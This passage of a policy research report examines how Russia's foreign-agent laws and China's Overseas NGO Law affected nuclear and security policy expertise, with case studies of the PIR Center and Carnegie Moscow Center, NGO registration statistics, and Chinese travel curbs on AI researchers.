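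The ministry also warns that public information can be sensitive. In June 2026 it said that spies paid people to do research tasks and take photographs at military and technology exhibitions, and that the details could add up to secrets (Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026)). In December it described an unemployed man whose foreign contact had assured him that the roads, bridges and stations he was photographing were "public". The authorities punished him anyway, CCTV News reported. He suspected that he was working for a spy, so his case differs greatly from that of a scholar who cites published papers. But the ministry's reasoning about collecting public facts could apply to a database of China's computing centres.

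Other warnings concern common habits among scientists. One researcher submitted a paper abroad without his institution's confidentiality review, and its appendix revealed technical details. A visiting scholar kept unpublished data on a foreign cloud drive. Others answered technical questions too freely at overseas forums and online seminars. Institutions or authorities held people accountable in the first two cases, but Global Times' *Ministry of State Security article warns researchers about unintentional leaks* does not specify the punishments. A Chinese partner who insists on reviewing slides before a workshop may be following these rules rather than trying to control the conclusions.

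### Restrictions on AI researchers

The Chinese authorities first warned people in AI about travel and later began requiring permits. In early 2025 they told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, they feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* notes that the advice came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang and was not a formal ban.

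By May 2026 some leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials chose people for their perceived importance as well as their rank or employer. University researchers and nuclear scientists had faced similar limits for years. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither newspaper could establish how many people the rules cover.

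The state security ministry has also named AI, rare earths and semiconductors as targets of foreign spies, in a notice covered by Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI*. When the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI risks in September 2026, he stressed safety, but mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Officials in Beijing may therefore be receptive to a foreign funder who says that a project concerns AI safety, but the minister's idea of safety includes guarding against foreigners who collect information.

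None of these reports describes anyone being prosecuted for AI safety research. The travel rules are meant for people who know how the leading models work, and a law professor who writes about AI regulation has far less to disclose. Technical safety researchers are at greater risk, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can require access to its weights or unpublished results.

China's commerce ministry has proposed a clearer boundary for some of that material. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), its draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. The draft exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain. Under it, a Chinese researcher could send a published safety paper abroad without an export licence,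 but would probably need one to send a foreign evaluator the unreleased weights of a covered model. But the exemption applies only to export controls and would not bind the state security ministry.

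## What happened to Russia's foreign-funded nuclear policy institutes

The PIR Center, Vladimir Orlov's nuclear-policy institute in Moscow, turned 20 in April 2014. The head of the presidential administration, the defence minister and the foreign minister all sent congratulations, which the PIR Center displays in its online museum. On 3 September that year, the Justice Ministry listed the institute as a foreign agent.

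PIR is a good test of whether Russia's laws severely weakened its nuclear-policy community, because there is evidence about PIR from before the listing, from 2019 and from 2025. It can also be compared with the Carnegie Moscow Center and with scholars at state institutes. The Carnegie center was a branch of an American think tank, so it could not survive by giving up foreign money. The scholars drew Russian salaries, so the funding laws threatened them much less.

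### PIR's eighteen months as a foreign agent

The ministry listed PIR on the two standard grounds, foreign funding and political activity, according to The Moscow Times' *Justice Ministry Adds Nuclear Research Center to 'Foreign Agents' List* (2014). *Stigmatisierte NGOs in Russland* (Rindt and Weichsel, 2016), an annotated copy of the ministry's register, lists the donors as the Dutch and British embassies, the MacArthur Foundation, "Nuclear Threat" (presumably the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington) and an American "Center for policy studies". The Carnegie Corporation of New York also funded PIR but is not listed, so the list may cover only the grants the ministry cited.

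PIR's income before and after the listing is unknown. Neither the register nor the Carnegie Corporation's history of PIR gives any sums, and the MacArthur grant that PIR held in 2005 is little guide to its budget a decade later. It is fairly clear, though, that PIR stopped accepting foreign funding. The ministry suspended its foreign-agent status on 24 February 2016. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2016) reports that by then or soon afterwards the ministry had done the same for 15 other groups, acknowledging that they had stopped accepting foreign funding.

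Most groups did not get off the register this way. By late October 2016 the ministry had listed 147 groups. Rindt and Weichsel count 26 that were marked on the register as dissolved and another 11 that had dissolved but were not marked. Together these 37 were about a quarter of the listed groups, and more than twice the number that had left the register and kept operating. These figures cover all kinds of organization, and some groups may have closed for reasons unrelated to being listed, but they show that PIR's outcome was unusually good.

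Groups that criticized nuclear power or nuclear waste seem to have done worse. Partnership for Development, in Saratov, took part in public information events about expanding a nearby nuclear power station. The authorities accused it of using money from the American embassy to create an "illusion" of environmental danger, and it dissolved in November 2015. Bellona-Murmansk, a local environmental organization, had closed a month earlier. Ekozashchita in Kaliningrad, which campaigned on the dangers of nuclear power, stayed on the register. These were campaigning groups, while PIR trained diplomats, so they are not close equivalents. Still, if survival depended partly on being useful to the state, a count of surviving institutes will overstate how much independent criticism survived.

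Orlov stepped down as head of PIR, an independent institute, in April 2015, seven months after the listing. He kept a seat on its board and went on to run a centre at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Vladimir Orlov*. The profile says that he decided to leave, and nothing shows that the listing was the reason. His successor, Albert Zulkharneev, had worked at PIR since 2008. By 2023 Orlov was leading PIR again, according to On Think Tanks, a directory of research institutes.

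### What PIR could still do in 2019

The best year for judging what the funding laws did by themselves is 2019, because PIR had by then been dealing with the foreign-agent law for nearly five years and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine was still almost three years away.

PIR was still training people. That April it held its nineteenth annual school near Moscow, with students from the Urals, Siberia, Central Asia, the Caucasus and Brazil. In 2016, after the listing, it had also launched a joint master's degree in nonproliferation with MGIMO (the foreign ministry's university) and the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California. Students spent their first year in Moscow and their second in Monterey.

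From about 2017 PIR also organized what it called "Track 2.5" dialogues, in which Russian and American diplomats and experts met early-career participants. William Potter, who founded Monterey's nonproliferation centre, attended a session in New York in May 2019 and praised the young participants' civility, which he thought many professional diplomats had lost.

This account comes from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which had supported PIR for years and had reason to present the results favourably. Its article does not mention that the Russian government had listed PIR as a foreign agent. It attributes the centre's difficulties to the break between Russia and the West after 2014, and says that PIR had found "a stable footing".

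The article also doesn't say who was paying. If PIR had stopped taking foreign money by 2016, it is unclear how it could run a degree with a Californian institute and hold meetings in New York. The American partners may have paid for the American half of each project themselves and sent no money to Moscow. This is a guess, but it would fit both the ministry's decision to suspend PIR's status and the activities that followed.

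By most of the five signs, the funding laws had not hollowed PIR out by 2019. It was open, training specialists, and arguably in more regular contact with young Americans than before. Its independence is less certain. Orlov said that PIR meant to remain independent, but that the times called for "an understanding of realpolitik". Zulkharneev argued that if PIR's work was in demand and necessary, "there is no point in pressuring us". An institute that relies on its usefulness to officials for protection has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even if nobody asks it to.

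### PIR since the invasion

PIR Center's closest partner is now MGIMO. PIR's website now lists the joint degree with Monterey and a project on rebuilding the Russian-American dialogue under "archived projects". Its active projects for 2025–26 still cover its traditional subjects, including strategic stability and the future of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but also Russia's relations with Africa and the Gulf states, BRICS, and the uranium markets of the Sahel.

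PIR Center has replaced the American degree with a master's in international security at MGIMO, which enrolled 25 students in 2025. PIR Center's *Information Bulletin* (2026) lists students from Russia, China, Japan, Slovakia, Tajikistan and Chad. Some people PIR trained with Western support still work there. Sergey Semenov, whom the Carnegie Corporation photographed in 2019 as one of a new generation of experts, is a research fellow. In March 2025 he gave a seminar on using open sources in arms-control research.

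According to the bulletin, the PIR alumni community has 1,023 members in 62 countries. That total includes former interns, consultants and board members, so it doesn't show how many still work on nuclear policy. Newer subjects may also lack specialists. The main speaker at PIR's November 2025 seminar on artificial intelligence and international security was a member of its advisory board who is head of marketing at a technology company.

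PIR still publishes, though in a different form. In 2014 it had a quarterly journal, *Security Index*, with an English edition published through Routledge in London. Now it produces a yearbook of the same name with MGIMO. The latest volume, published online in December 2025, has 29 chapters by 27 experts. PIR has also revived the title of its first journal, *Yaderny Kontrol*, for an electronic bulletin. A February 2026 issue has interviews with Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who handles arms control, and Ivan Safranchuk, a member of PIR's advisory board.

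#### Who supports PIR now

Russian institutions appear to have taken over at least part of the foundations' role. PIR and MGIMO produced the yearbook under Priority-2030, a Russian programme for universities. A regional director at Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, sits on PIR's executive board, but that does not prove that Rosatom funds PIR. The bulletin's account of the yearbook gives no budget.

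PIR also has official approval. In November 2025 the People's Front, a political movement that Putin founded, gave it a prize as the best Russian non-profit for its contribution to international relations. Orlov used the occasion to complain that state bodies and companies were too cautious about backing non-profits, and that some saw no reason to help organizations that would "get the job done anyway". If even PIR finds it hard to get Russian support, a smaller or more critical institute would presumably find it harder.

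#### How much independence PIR lost

PIR describes the yearbook partly as a guide for foreigners to Russian approaches to security. Its authors include Ryabkov and the foreign minister of Belarus. The bulletin reprints praise from a Croatian reader, Bruno Rukavina, who found the first volume valuable as "both scholarship and positioning" and said that Russia's strategic worldview clearly shaped its analyses. His description seems accurate.

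A photograph in the same bulletin is more troubling. It shows a member of PIR's advisory board on the roof of a power unit at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2025. Russian forces seized the Ukrainian station in 2022, but the caption, which appears among friendly news about alumni, doesn't mention the seizure. An independent nuclear institute should be able to discuss a danger like an occupied nuclear power station.

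PIR was already on good terms with the state when it still had foreign grants. The first issues of its journal carried long interviews with officials. The Kremlin congratulated it on its tenth anniversary in 2004. Before the invasion, it helped to prepare and promote the Moscow Conference on International Security. PIR always needed access to ministries, because much of its value to Western partners came from knowing what officials there thought.

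The journal could also annoy officials, and Orlov was rather pleased when the foreign ministry complained about its article on missile technology. The foundations that paid for the journal did not answer to the ministry, so an angry official could not easily cut off its money. Today the ministry's university is PIR's partner in the yearbook and the master's degree, and losing that partnership would badly damage the centre.

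Some open discussion continues. In September 2025, PIR and MGIMO held a student debate on whether the threat of nuclear use in the next decade was real. The students prepared arguments for both sides and learned only a few hours beforehand which one they would defend. This format is good training, and it also meant that nobody had to present either answer as a personal opinion.

### The Carnegie Moscow Center and its scholars

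The Carnegie Moscow Center closed for a different reason. On 8 April 2022, six weeks after the invasion began, the Justice Ministry revoked the registrations of 15 international organizations, including Human Rights Watch and the centre's parent, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The ministry cited violations of Russian law without giving details. Human Rights Watch believed Russia was punishing it for its reporting on the war. Neither the ministry nor the endowment has given a similar explanation for Carnegie's case, but the timing suggests a similar motive.

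Dmitry Trenin, the centre's director, declined to comment on the closure, calling it a "sensitive topic", and has since written for PIR's yearbook. Andrei Kolesnikov, one of its leading analysts, told The Moscow Times that he was staying in Russia. Konstantin Gaaze, a sociologist who contributed to its work, had left. Others joined the endowment's new centre for Russia and Eurasia in Berlin, where, according to The Moscow Times, a number of leading experts from Russia now work. There does not seem to be a published count of how many of the closed centre's staff left the country or found other research posts in Russia.

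Russia applied both funding laws to the endowment only after the office had closed. It added the endowment to the list of foreign agents on 14 April 2023, according to TASS. Prosecutors declared the endowment undesirable on 1 July 2024, and the Justice Ministry published the decision on 18 July.

The later designations still cut off the scholars who had left Russia from colleagues who had stayed. Until July 2024, a scholar in Moscow could write for the Berlin centre at the risk of being designated a foreign agent. Since the ban that month, doing so has been an offence.

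The Carnegie Moscow Center suffered every loss on the list, because it no longer exists in Russia. Its former scholars in Berlin can publish what they like about Russian nuclear policy, which PIR's researchers in Moscow can't safely do. But in 2000 the centre could bring senior Russian officials and Western specialists to the same conference, and an organization that Russian prosecutors have banned can't do that from Berlin. Its scholars have lost a regular way to question Russian policymakers or change their minds.

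### The scholars who lost their seats on the Security Council's advisory body

Working for a state institute did not fully protect experts either. In early March 2022, more than 100 specialists, 23 of them Russian, signed an appeal organized through a dialogue on reducing the risk of military confrontation between Russia and NATO. The appeal expressed extreme concern about the crisis in Europe. Without singling out Russia for blame, it called on all parties to cease fire unconditionally, negotiate a settlement, hold new talks on strategic stability and refrain from threatening nuclear rhetoric.

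On 28 March Putin signed a decree removing four of the Russian signatories from the scientific council that advises Russia's Security Council. Kimball (2022), in *Kremlin Censors Independent Voices on Foreign Affairs*, identifies them:

| Scholar | Post at the time |
| --- | --- |
| Alexey Gromyko | Director, Institute of Europe, Russian Academy of Sciences |
| Alexander Nikitin | Director, Center for Euro-Atlantic Security, MGIMO |
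| Alexander Panov | Chief researcher, Institute for the USA and Canada, Russian Academy of Sciences |
| Sergey Rogov | Scientific director, Institute for the USA and Canada |

The council's staff said the decree was meant to "update" its structure. Gromyko said nobody had told the four why they had to leave. The link between their departure and the appeal is therefore an inference, but a strong one, since all four had signed the appeal less than four weeks earlier. Kimball's sympathies are clear, because he heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, which had worked with Rogov.

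Rogov, who was 73, was the council's most senior member and co-chaired the dialogue that produced the appeal. He had also taken part for years in meetings where American, European and Russian experts talked with officials. Those meetings are more useful if the Russian participants can report back to their government and be heard. The remaining 148 members could also see that their colleagues had probably been removed for signing a fairly cautious statement with foreigners. Only four of the 152 members lost their seats, and Kimball does not report that any of them lost his job.

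The removals had no obvious connection to foreign grants. These men led or worked at state institutions, which the foreign-agent law exempts, and Putin could have signed the same decree without that law.

State institutes continued to employ specialists. Oleg Krivolapov, who heads the department of military and political research at Rogov's institute, gave a seminar for PIR on missile defence in September 2025. It is less clear what happened to the main university-based group of the 1990s, the arms-control centre at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. Eugene Miasnikov's departure in 2016 was a loss, but it isn't enough evidence to tell whether the centre declined or why.

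### Separating the causes

The dates help to distinguish what the funding laws did from what the war did.

| Loss | When | Most likely main cause | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIR's foreign grants | 2014–16 | Foreign-agent law | Giving up foreign money was the usual way off the register |
| MacArthur's Russian programme | 2015 | Both funding laws and the patriotic stop-list | MacArthur's president blamed the laws; the foundation had expected to stay |
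| Four scholars' seats on the scientific council | March 2022 | Invasion | They had signed an appeal for a ceasefire |
| Carnegie Moscow Center | April 2022 | Invasion | Russia used the funding laws against Carnegie only later |
| PIR's joint degree and its project on Russian-American dialogue | By 2025 | Probably the invasion | The degree began after PIR's listing and was running well in 2019 |

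It is harder to tell whether the 2014 break with the West led the ministry to list PIR. The listing came about six months after Russia annexed Crimea, but also soon after the ministry gained the power, in June 2014, to list organizations without their consent. The ministry listed 14 groups between then and early October, so it might well have listed PIR that autumn even without the annexation.

Russia also continued to cooperate on nuclear questions after the events of 2014. Its diplomats helped to negotiate the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, and in 2021 they seem to have kept later talks from collapsing more than once. *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation* (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues, 2024) traces growing disagreement to about a decade before the invasion, and a much sharper split to the invasion itself. It notes that Russia's 2023 foreign-policy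 concept gives nonproliferation less priority than before. Potter, who had enjoyed the New York dialogue in 2019, observed after NPT meetings in 2023 that traditional cooperation between Washington and Moscow was "now nonexistent". A government that no longer wants to cooperate on nonproliferation has less use for experts who can explain how to do it, whether their funding is foreign or domestic.

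The foundations would also have changed their funding somewhat without the law. MacArthur ended its nuclear grantmaking worldwide in the early 2020s for reasons that had little to do with Russian law, so PIR would probably have lost one of its most important early donors within a decade even if the Justice Ministry had not acted against it. The law ended the funding sooner and stopped PIR from looking for another foreign funder.

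That may be the most important effect of the funding laws. They did not close PIR, and in 2019 the damage looked modest. But when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, PIR could not lawfully use foreign money without returning to the register. It depended on Russian partners, whereas a centre with several independent funders might have considered publishing criticism of Russia's nuclear threats. Russia had also made it a crime to report independently on the war or to oppose it in public. Those laws might have silenced PIR even if it had kept its foreign money, so it is hard to say how much difference the money would have made.

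Of these signs, contact with foreigners has the worst data. There seems to be no count of Russian participants in track-two dialogues before and after 2022. The closest substitute is the number of Russians who signed the March 2022 appeal, 23, which gives a rough minimum size for one such network at the start of the war.

Some contact survives. PIR staff attended an NPT meeting at the United Nations in New York in spring 2025, and its yearbook has contributors from France, Switzerland and Canada. Fyodor Lukyanov, a Russian foreign-policy analyst, spoke at a roundtable of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, on the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons. In the recording on The Trialogue, a podcast, he describes Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits for another year and calls it "a very rational position". Plenty of Western experts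 would agree, but a listener can't tell whether he would have felt free to criticize the offer if he had thought it was bad.

### The case that enough expertise survived

The foundations have arguably largely achieved their original purpose, which was for Russia to have people who understood nonproliferation. The country now has a master's programme, monthly seminars and hundreds of alumni in ministries and companies, and Russian institutions do much of the work. If Russia and the United States return to serious arms talks, some of the Russian officials involved will probably have learned the subject at PIR.

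This argument has some merit, because experts can be useful without being independent. Evgeny Velikhov's committee on missile defence, for example, worked within the Soviet state. A well-trained Russian official who defends a bad policy is also easier to negotiate with than one who doesn't understand it.

But Western governments and foundations were paying for more than competent officials. They also wanted Russian experts who would say publicly when they thought their own government was wrong, which made their agreement with it credible. A Russian specialist who now writes that Moscow's position on missile inspections is reasonable may be sincere, but foreign readers have much less reason to be persuaded than they did in 2000, because they know that a specialist who wrote the opposite could be punished.

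## What happened to foreign-supported policy research in China

In Russia, the histories of a few institutes show what nuclear-policy experts lost. The evidence on China's Overseas NGO Law is mainly police statistics, interviews with people who run foreign organizations, and a few specialists' accounts. It covers charities and chambers of commerce much better than it covers security researchers.

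### How many foreign NGOs worked in China before and after the law

Nobody knows how many foreign NGOs worked in China before 2017. Holbig and Lang's *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society* cites estimates of 1,000 to 3,000 working without registration between 2002 and 2012. The German Marshall Fund's *Hope Is With the People* gives a range of 1,000 to 6,000 for the 2010s, including registered organizations. Chinese government reports give a figure of more than 7,000, but ChinaFile's *Six Months In* (2017) says the origin of that figure is unknown.

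The figures since 2017 are much better, because the police ministry publishes registrations and filings. China Development Brief's *The Statistics on ONGO Registrations and Temporary Activities by December 2019* translates one of the ministry's summaries, and most of the other counts below also come from ministry data.

| Date | Representative offices | Temporary activities filed since 2017 | Source |
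| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2017 | 144 | 130 | ChinaFile |
| August 2017 | 186 | Not given | China Development Brief |
| December 2019 | 511 | 2,442 | China Development Brief |
| September 2020 | 544 | 2,922 | Holbig and Lang |
| Late 2021 | 591 | 3,755 | Sidel |
| Second half of 2024 | 758, of which 86 had closed | 6,265 | German Marshall Fund |
| January 2025 | 779 | Over 6,600 | Kuo |
| March 2026 | 728 | Not given | Morgan Lewis |

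The number of open offices rose from 672 in 2024 to 728 in March 2026. The January 2025 total of 779 seems to include offices that had already closed, so the later drop to 728 is probably not a real decline.

New registrations of foreign NGOs fell from 291 in 2017 to 49 in 2020, according to ChinaFile's *A Look Back at Foreign NGOs in China in 2020* (2021). They rose to 62 in 2025, which Morgan Lewis calls a five-year high.

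The 7,000 and 728 figures count different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that nine in ten foreign NGOs had left. One organization can have several offices. World Vision had six by mid-2017, each in a different province, and the 544 offices in September 2020 belonged to 460 organizations.

Many more organizations work without an office. By September 2020, 1,008 had filed at least one temporary activity. Some of these also had offices, so between 1,008 and 1,468 organizations had used at least one of the two legal routes. That is no decline from the lowest estimate for the years before the law, but a fall of about 80% or more from 7,000.

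This comparison still makes the law look less restrictive than it is, because it counts an organization that held one workshop in 2018 the same as one that works in China every month. According to ChinaFile, 217 of the 336 organizations that had carried out temporary activities by June 2018 had done so only once.

Other groups don't appear in the statistics because they never registered. In 2021 police visited several international organizations that were still operating unregistered and urged them to open representative offices, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (2021). Many were foundations, trade associations and membership bodies. It is also unclear whether the estimates from before the law included foreign chambers of commerce, which now make up a large share of the registered offices. If they didn't, the number of charities and research groups fell more steeply than the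 totals show.

ChinaFile's *'The New Normal' for Foreign NGOs in 2020* (2020) warned that counting registrations would not show what was happening in practice. ChinaFile had by then spent three years compiling them.

### How many of them work on security or technology policy

The offices work on trade more than any other field, while the temporary activities most often concern education. In the first half of 2017, 67 of the 144 offices did some trade-related work, 33 worked on education and 29 on health. Only two of the 130 temporary activities concerned trade, while 32 concerned education and 23 poverty. The pattern had barely changed by 2020, when trade and industry groups made up half of all offices and about half of temporary activities involved education. According to Conventus Law, the recovery in 2024 also included professional bodies such as the accountancy associations ACCA and CPA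 Australia.

Nobody seems to have published a count of offices or activities that concern security or technology policy. ChinaFile sorts its data into 27 fields, including "International Relations/Exchange" and "Technology", but none of them is for security.

The police statistics give a rough upper limit on the number of offices that mainly study security. At the end of 2019, 83% of the 511 offices worked in five fields: the economy, education, poverty and disaster relief, health, and the environment. That leaves about 86 offices for everything else, including culture, sport, science and international relations. The security offices can only be a fraction of those 86, unless the police counted some of them under education or the economy.

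The German Marshall Fund seems to contradict this. It reports that trade and international relations were the two most common fields by 2022, whereas a 2012 study found that the environment, health and education ranked highest among organizations with a single field. It gives no number for international relations. The most likely explanation is that an office can have several fields in its figures, as in ChinaFile's, and that "international relations" includes sister-city offices and friendship societies. If so, the category could rank high even if there was little research on foreign policy.

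Temporary activities are even harder to classify, because organizers can choose bland titles. In 2017 two American groups filed an activity titled "Guest Lecture by Chinese-American Writer Helen Zia". ChinaFile counted it as education, though the lecture was about a documentary on race relations in the United States and Zia is also a well-known activist. A university workshop on missile defence could easily be counted as education too.

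A sensitive title does not always stop an activity. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute, a human-rights organization, has filed three activities with "human rights" in their titles, according to ChinaFile.

### Which organizations the authorities favour

Ye and Heiss tried to explain why China gives some foreign organizations more freedom than others. They sorted all 593 active offices registered between 2017 and 2021 by field and counted how many of the mainland's 32 provinces and equivalent regions each could work in, treating a higher number as a sign of greater freedom. About 40% of the offices could work nationwide and 30% in only one province.

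They used a Bayesian regression suited to data that cluster at both ends of the range to predict the reach of a hypothetical organization in each field, holding its other characteristics constant.

| Field | Chance of nationwide permission | Chance of permission for one province only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arts and culture | 72–77% | 6–9% |
| Most other fields | About 45–60% | About 15–30% |
| Education | 20–25% | 44–50% |

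Ye and Heiss attribute the result for education to officials' fear of Western influence in schools and universities. That is plausible, and would be bad news for anyone who wants to train Chinese researchers. Another possible explanation is that many education charities want to support only a few schools. The model includes a measure of whether an organization's stated purpose is local, but this may miss some of these charities.

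Offices that registered later also tended to get wider permission. The predicted chance of nationwide permission rose from 39–44% in 2017 to 54–59% by the end of 2021. Ye and Heiss say they lack the theory to explain this.

More basically, the regression includes only organizations that obtained an office, so it can't show why others failed to get one. Geographic reach is also a poor measure of a think tank's freedom. A disaster charity may need permission to work in 20 provinces, but an arms-control institute could do nearly everything it wanted in Beijing if the police left its research alone. The 2024 paper is an unfinished draft that still contains notes between its authors.

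Ye and Heiss compare two environmental groups to help explain why some organizations are excluded. The Nature Conservancy, which describes its approach as non-confrontational, got an office in May 2017 with permission to work in 27 provinces. Greenpeace, which stages protests and publicizes environmental abuses, had no office and had instead filed 67 temporary activities, more than ten a year. Because both groups work on the environment, their field alone can't explain the difference, which Ye and Heiss attribute to Greenpeace's confrontational methods. Two organizations aren't enough to prove this, but the explanation is consistent with Ye and Heiss's finding that no human-rights advocacy group had managed to register.

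Policy research lies between the two. An institute that studies verification techniques with a Chinese laboratory looks like The Nature Conservancy. If it also publishes estimates of China's warhead numbers, officials may see it as closer to Greenpeace.

### Partners who withdrew before the law took effect

Holbig and Lang studied how organizations adapted. Between 2016 and summer 2020 they conducted 28 interviews with Chinese and foreign practitioners and experts, attended conferences and read policy documents. They considered four possible outcomes:

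- In "no change", everyone ignores the law and relies on informal relationships, as many had before.
- In "restraining", the authorities enforce it strictly across the board.
- In "recalibrating", they enforce it unevenly, and Chinese organizations gradually replace some foreign ones.
- In "reorienting", foreign organizations adapt their work to China's own international agenda, such as the Belt and Road Initiative.

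They rejected only "no change", because behaviour had already shifted while the law was a draft. After Chinese state media announced the draft in late 2014, some local governments and Chinese NGOs limited or ended work with foreign organizations, more than a year before the law passed.

Nanfeiyan, a group in Guangdong province that helped migrant workers, had contracts from the local government and money from foreign sponsors, including Oxfam. Directly after the announcement, police stepped up monitoring of its foreign ties and its official partners began to withdraw. In 2015 the authorities drove the group underground and arrested its founder on embezzlement charges. They released him on bail in April 2016, the month the law passed. Labour rights were already a sensitive subject, so a physics department would not have faced the same danger. But a study that starts in January 2017 will miss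 partners who had withdrawn by then.

Holbig and Lang found that once the law was in force, the authorities were more accommodating than many had feared. There was no mass departure of foreign organizations. The police had not directly refused any registrations, but unwanted organizations failed to find a Chinese sponsor. Long-established social programmes reported few changes apart from extra paperwork. The more serious problems were the decline in foreign funding for work in China, which is partly the funders' own doing, and the withdrawal of Chinese partners, who cited political difficulties, red tape or caution.

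Two leaders of foreign NGOs said that police had asked their China offices about English-language publications by their headquarters or sister organizations abroad. The publications had seemed critical of China's behaviour in developing countries, and both leaders worried about the safety of their Chinese staff. A think tank with a Beijing office may therefore soften a report that it writes and publishes in Washington.

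### A European organization and its lost networks

The University of Nottingham's Asia Research Institute interviewed people at 24 organizations in five European countries and wrote 17 anonymous case studies, which ChinaFile has summarized. One covers an organization that ran exchanges on environmental and climate policy. Before the law, its main partner was a government-founded Chinese NGO that nonetheless supported the growth of civil society. Through this partner, the organization built a network of state agencies, think tanks, universities and grassroots groups, and it chose whom to work with more or less freely.

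Registration took a long time. The official supervisory units were hard to reach and had little interest in civil society. The organization eventually registered under one that didn't share its aims, then had to wait several more months for the unit to reorganize before it could start meaningful projects.

The organization said that a hierarchy under the police ministry was replacing its own networks. It also complained about the quality of international dialogues, saying that organizers now favoured loyal participants who made propaganda statements, while others took a risk by speaking freely. This is some of the closest evidence available on track-two meetings, because these were policy dialogues between Europeans and Chinese, though not security talks.

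Other cases were milder. In one exchange programme between Europe and China, the Chinese partner insisted on the final say over who took part and tried to drop social justice from the agenda. Chinese police also asked to screen the presentations in advance. The Europeans refused to change the agenda or allow the screening, and the programme continued. Another organization had about thirty Chinese partners, a third of them universities or government-organized NGOs. In 2018 a small number of the partners withdrew, and a few cancelled projects already under way.

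The case studies are anonymous, cover only the law's first years and rely on the European side's accounts. They sometimes use heated language, referring to poisoned trust and "public security hysteria". A Chinese partner might say it was protecting the programme by keeping it within the rules. But the complaints are specific and match what Holbig and Lang heard separately.

### Tighter controls on universities

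Most Chinese security experts work at universities or state institutes, so the extra controls Sidel describes there matter more for them than the number of foreign offices. Sidel reports that by 2021, Party, security and academic officials regularly told Chinese academics to decline invitations to travel or collaborate, or refused them permission. Outside agencies also vetted the Chinese staff on each project. He concluded that these controls had "shut down most collaborations" with foreign universities, foundations and nonprofits. Some non-sensitive projects and personal friendships survived.

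He argued that official policy would have prevented most exchange even without the pandemic. Nobody could check this at the time, but later figures allow a partial test. Organizations filed 1,020 temporary activities in 2019, 767 in 2020, and about 900 a year between late 2021 and January 2025. Activity therefore recovered most of the way, even though strict pandemic controls remained for part of that period. However, many of those filings were probably for schools and charities, and academic cooperation under separate education rules may not appear in them at all. The recovery weakens the claim that exchange in general had stopped, but it doesn't show that exchange on sensitive subjects resumed.

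Some contact has also moved outside China. Kuo's December 2025 interview with him covered five kinds of response to the law: "survivors, hibernators, regionalizers, work-arounders, and leavers". Some organizations had moved their activities to neighbouring jurisdictions. A dialogue that moves from Beijing to another Asian capital is no longer counted in the Chinese statistics, even if the same people attend. But the Chinese participants then need their university's permission to travel.

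### Whether security expertise was hollowed out

None of these studies examines security experts separately, so what follows is mostly inference from what happened to other organizations and from how Chinese security research was funded before the law.

The law probably did little damage to funding or institutes. Most of these experts drew state salaries, so the strongest version of the claim, that the law left China without security experts, is very unlikely. MacArthur's grants to Fudan University's arms-control programme had ended in 1999, long before anyone drafted the law. The Ford Foundation, another early funder, registered a Beijing office under the new law, with the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries as its supervisory unit. Ford can therefore still make grants in China, though the association might not welcome a proposal to study weaknesses in China's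 nuclear policy.

The effect on people would take longer to appear. Shen Dingli and Wu Xinbo both spent time at American institutions. The Overseas NGO Law does not forbid such visits, but a young scholar now needs permission from a university that may prefer to refuse. If fewer young scholars go, China could have as many specialists as before, but fewer of them would know their American counterparts well. This would become obvious only as Shen's generation retires. Testing this would require comparing the foreign training of specialists who began their careers before and after 2017.

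The evidence of loss is strongest for contact between Chinese experts and their foreign partners. Sidel, the German researchers and the European organizations all describe Chinese partners who became more cautious or had to ask more people for permission. Foreign analysts also had reason to stay away after China detained Michael Kovrig in 2018. Nuclear specialists were probably affected too, since the trend reached even people who work on climate policy.

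Foreigners have probably also lost much of their ability to convene meetings on their own terms. The Chinese partner answers to the police for a temporary activity, so it has strong reason to control the speakers and the agenda. However, the change may be smaller in security work than in environmental work, where grassroots groups had more independence to lose. Most Chinese participants in nuclear dialogues already came from state bodies, and even in 2010 an academic among them would have thought about the consequences before criticizing China's nuclear posture to foreigners.

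For the same reason, the law's effect on independence is hard to judge. Comparing what Chinese security scholars published before and after the law would help, but a decline could also reflect the Party's growing control over universities or worsening relations with the United States. Those changes happened in the same years as the law and probably damaged foreign contact more than the police paperwork did. On this evidence, "hollowed out" is too strong a description of Chinese security expertise. China's specialists have probably lost a good part of their foreign contacts, and the law is only partly responsible.

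### The argument for letting foreign NGOs back

Chinese officials defend the controls on security grounds. Hao Yunhong, who then headed the police ministry's office for foreign NGOs, said police involvement was needed to stop such groups from harming "China's national security interests", according to The China Project's *How China regulates foreign non-governmental organizations* (2019). This fear predates the law, and Ye and Heiss quote a 2006 article in a Communist Party newspaper which warned that foreign NGOs would gather military, political and economic information.

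Officials can also cite the growing number of offices as evidence that law-abiding groups are welcome, though the count was bound to rise because it started from zero when the law took effect. Li (2020), in the state-owned China Daily, reported a steady rise from 305 at the end of 2017 to 524 two years later.

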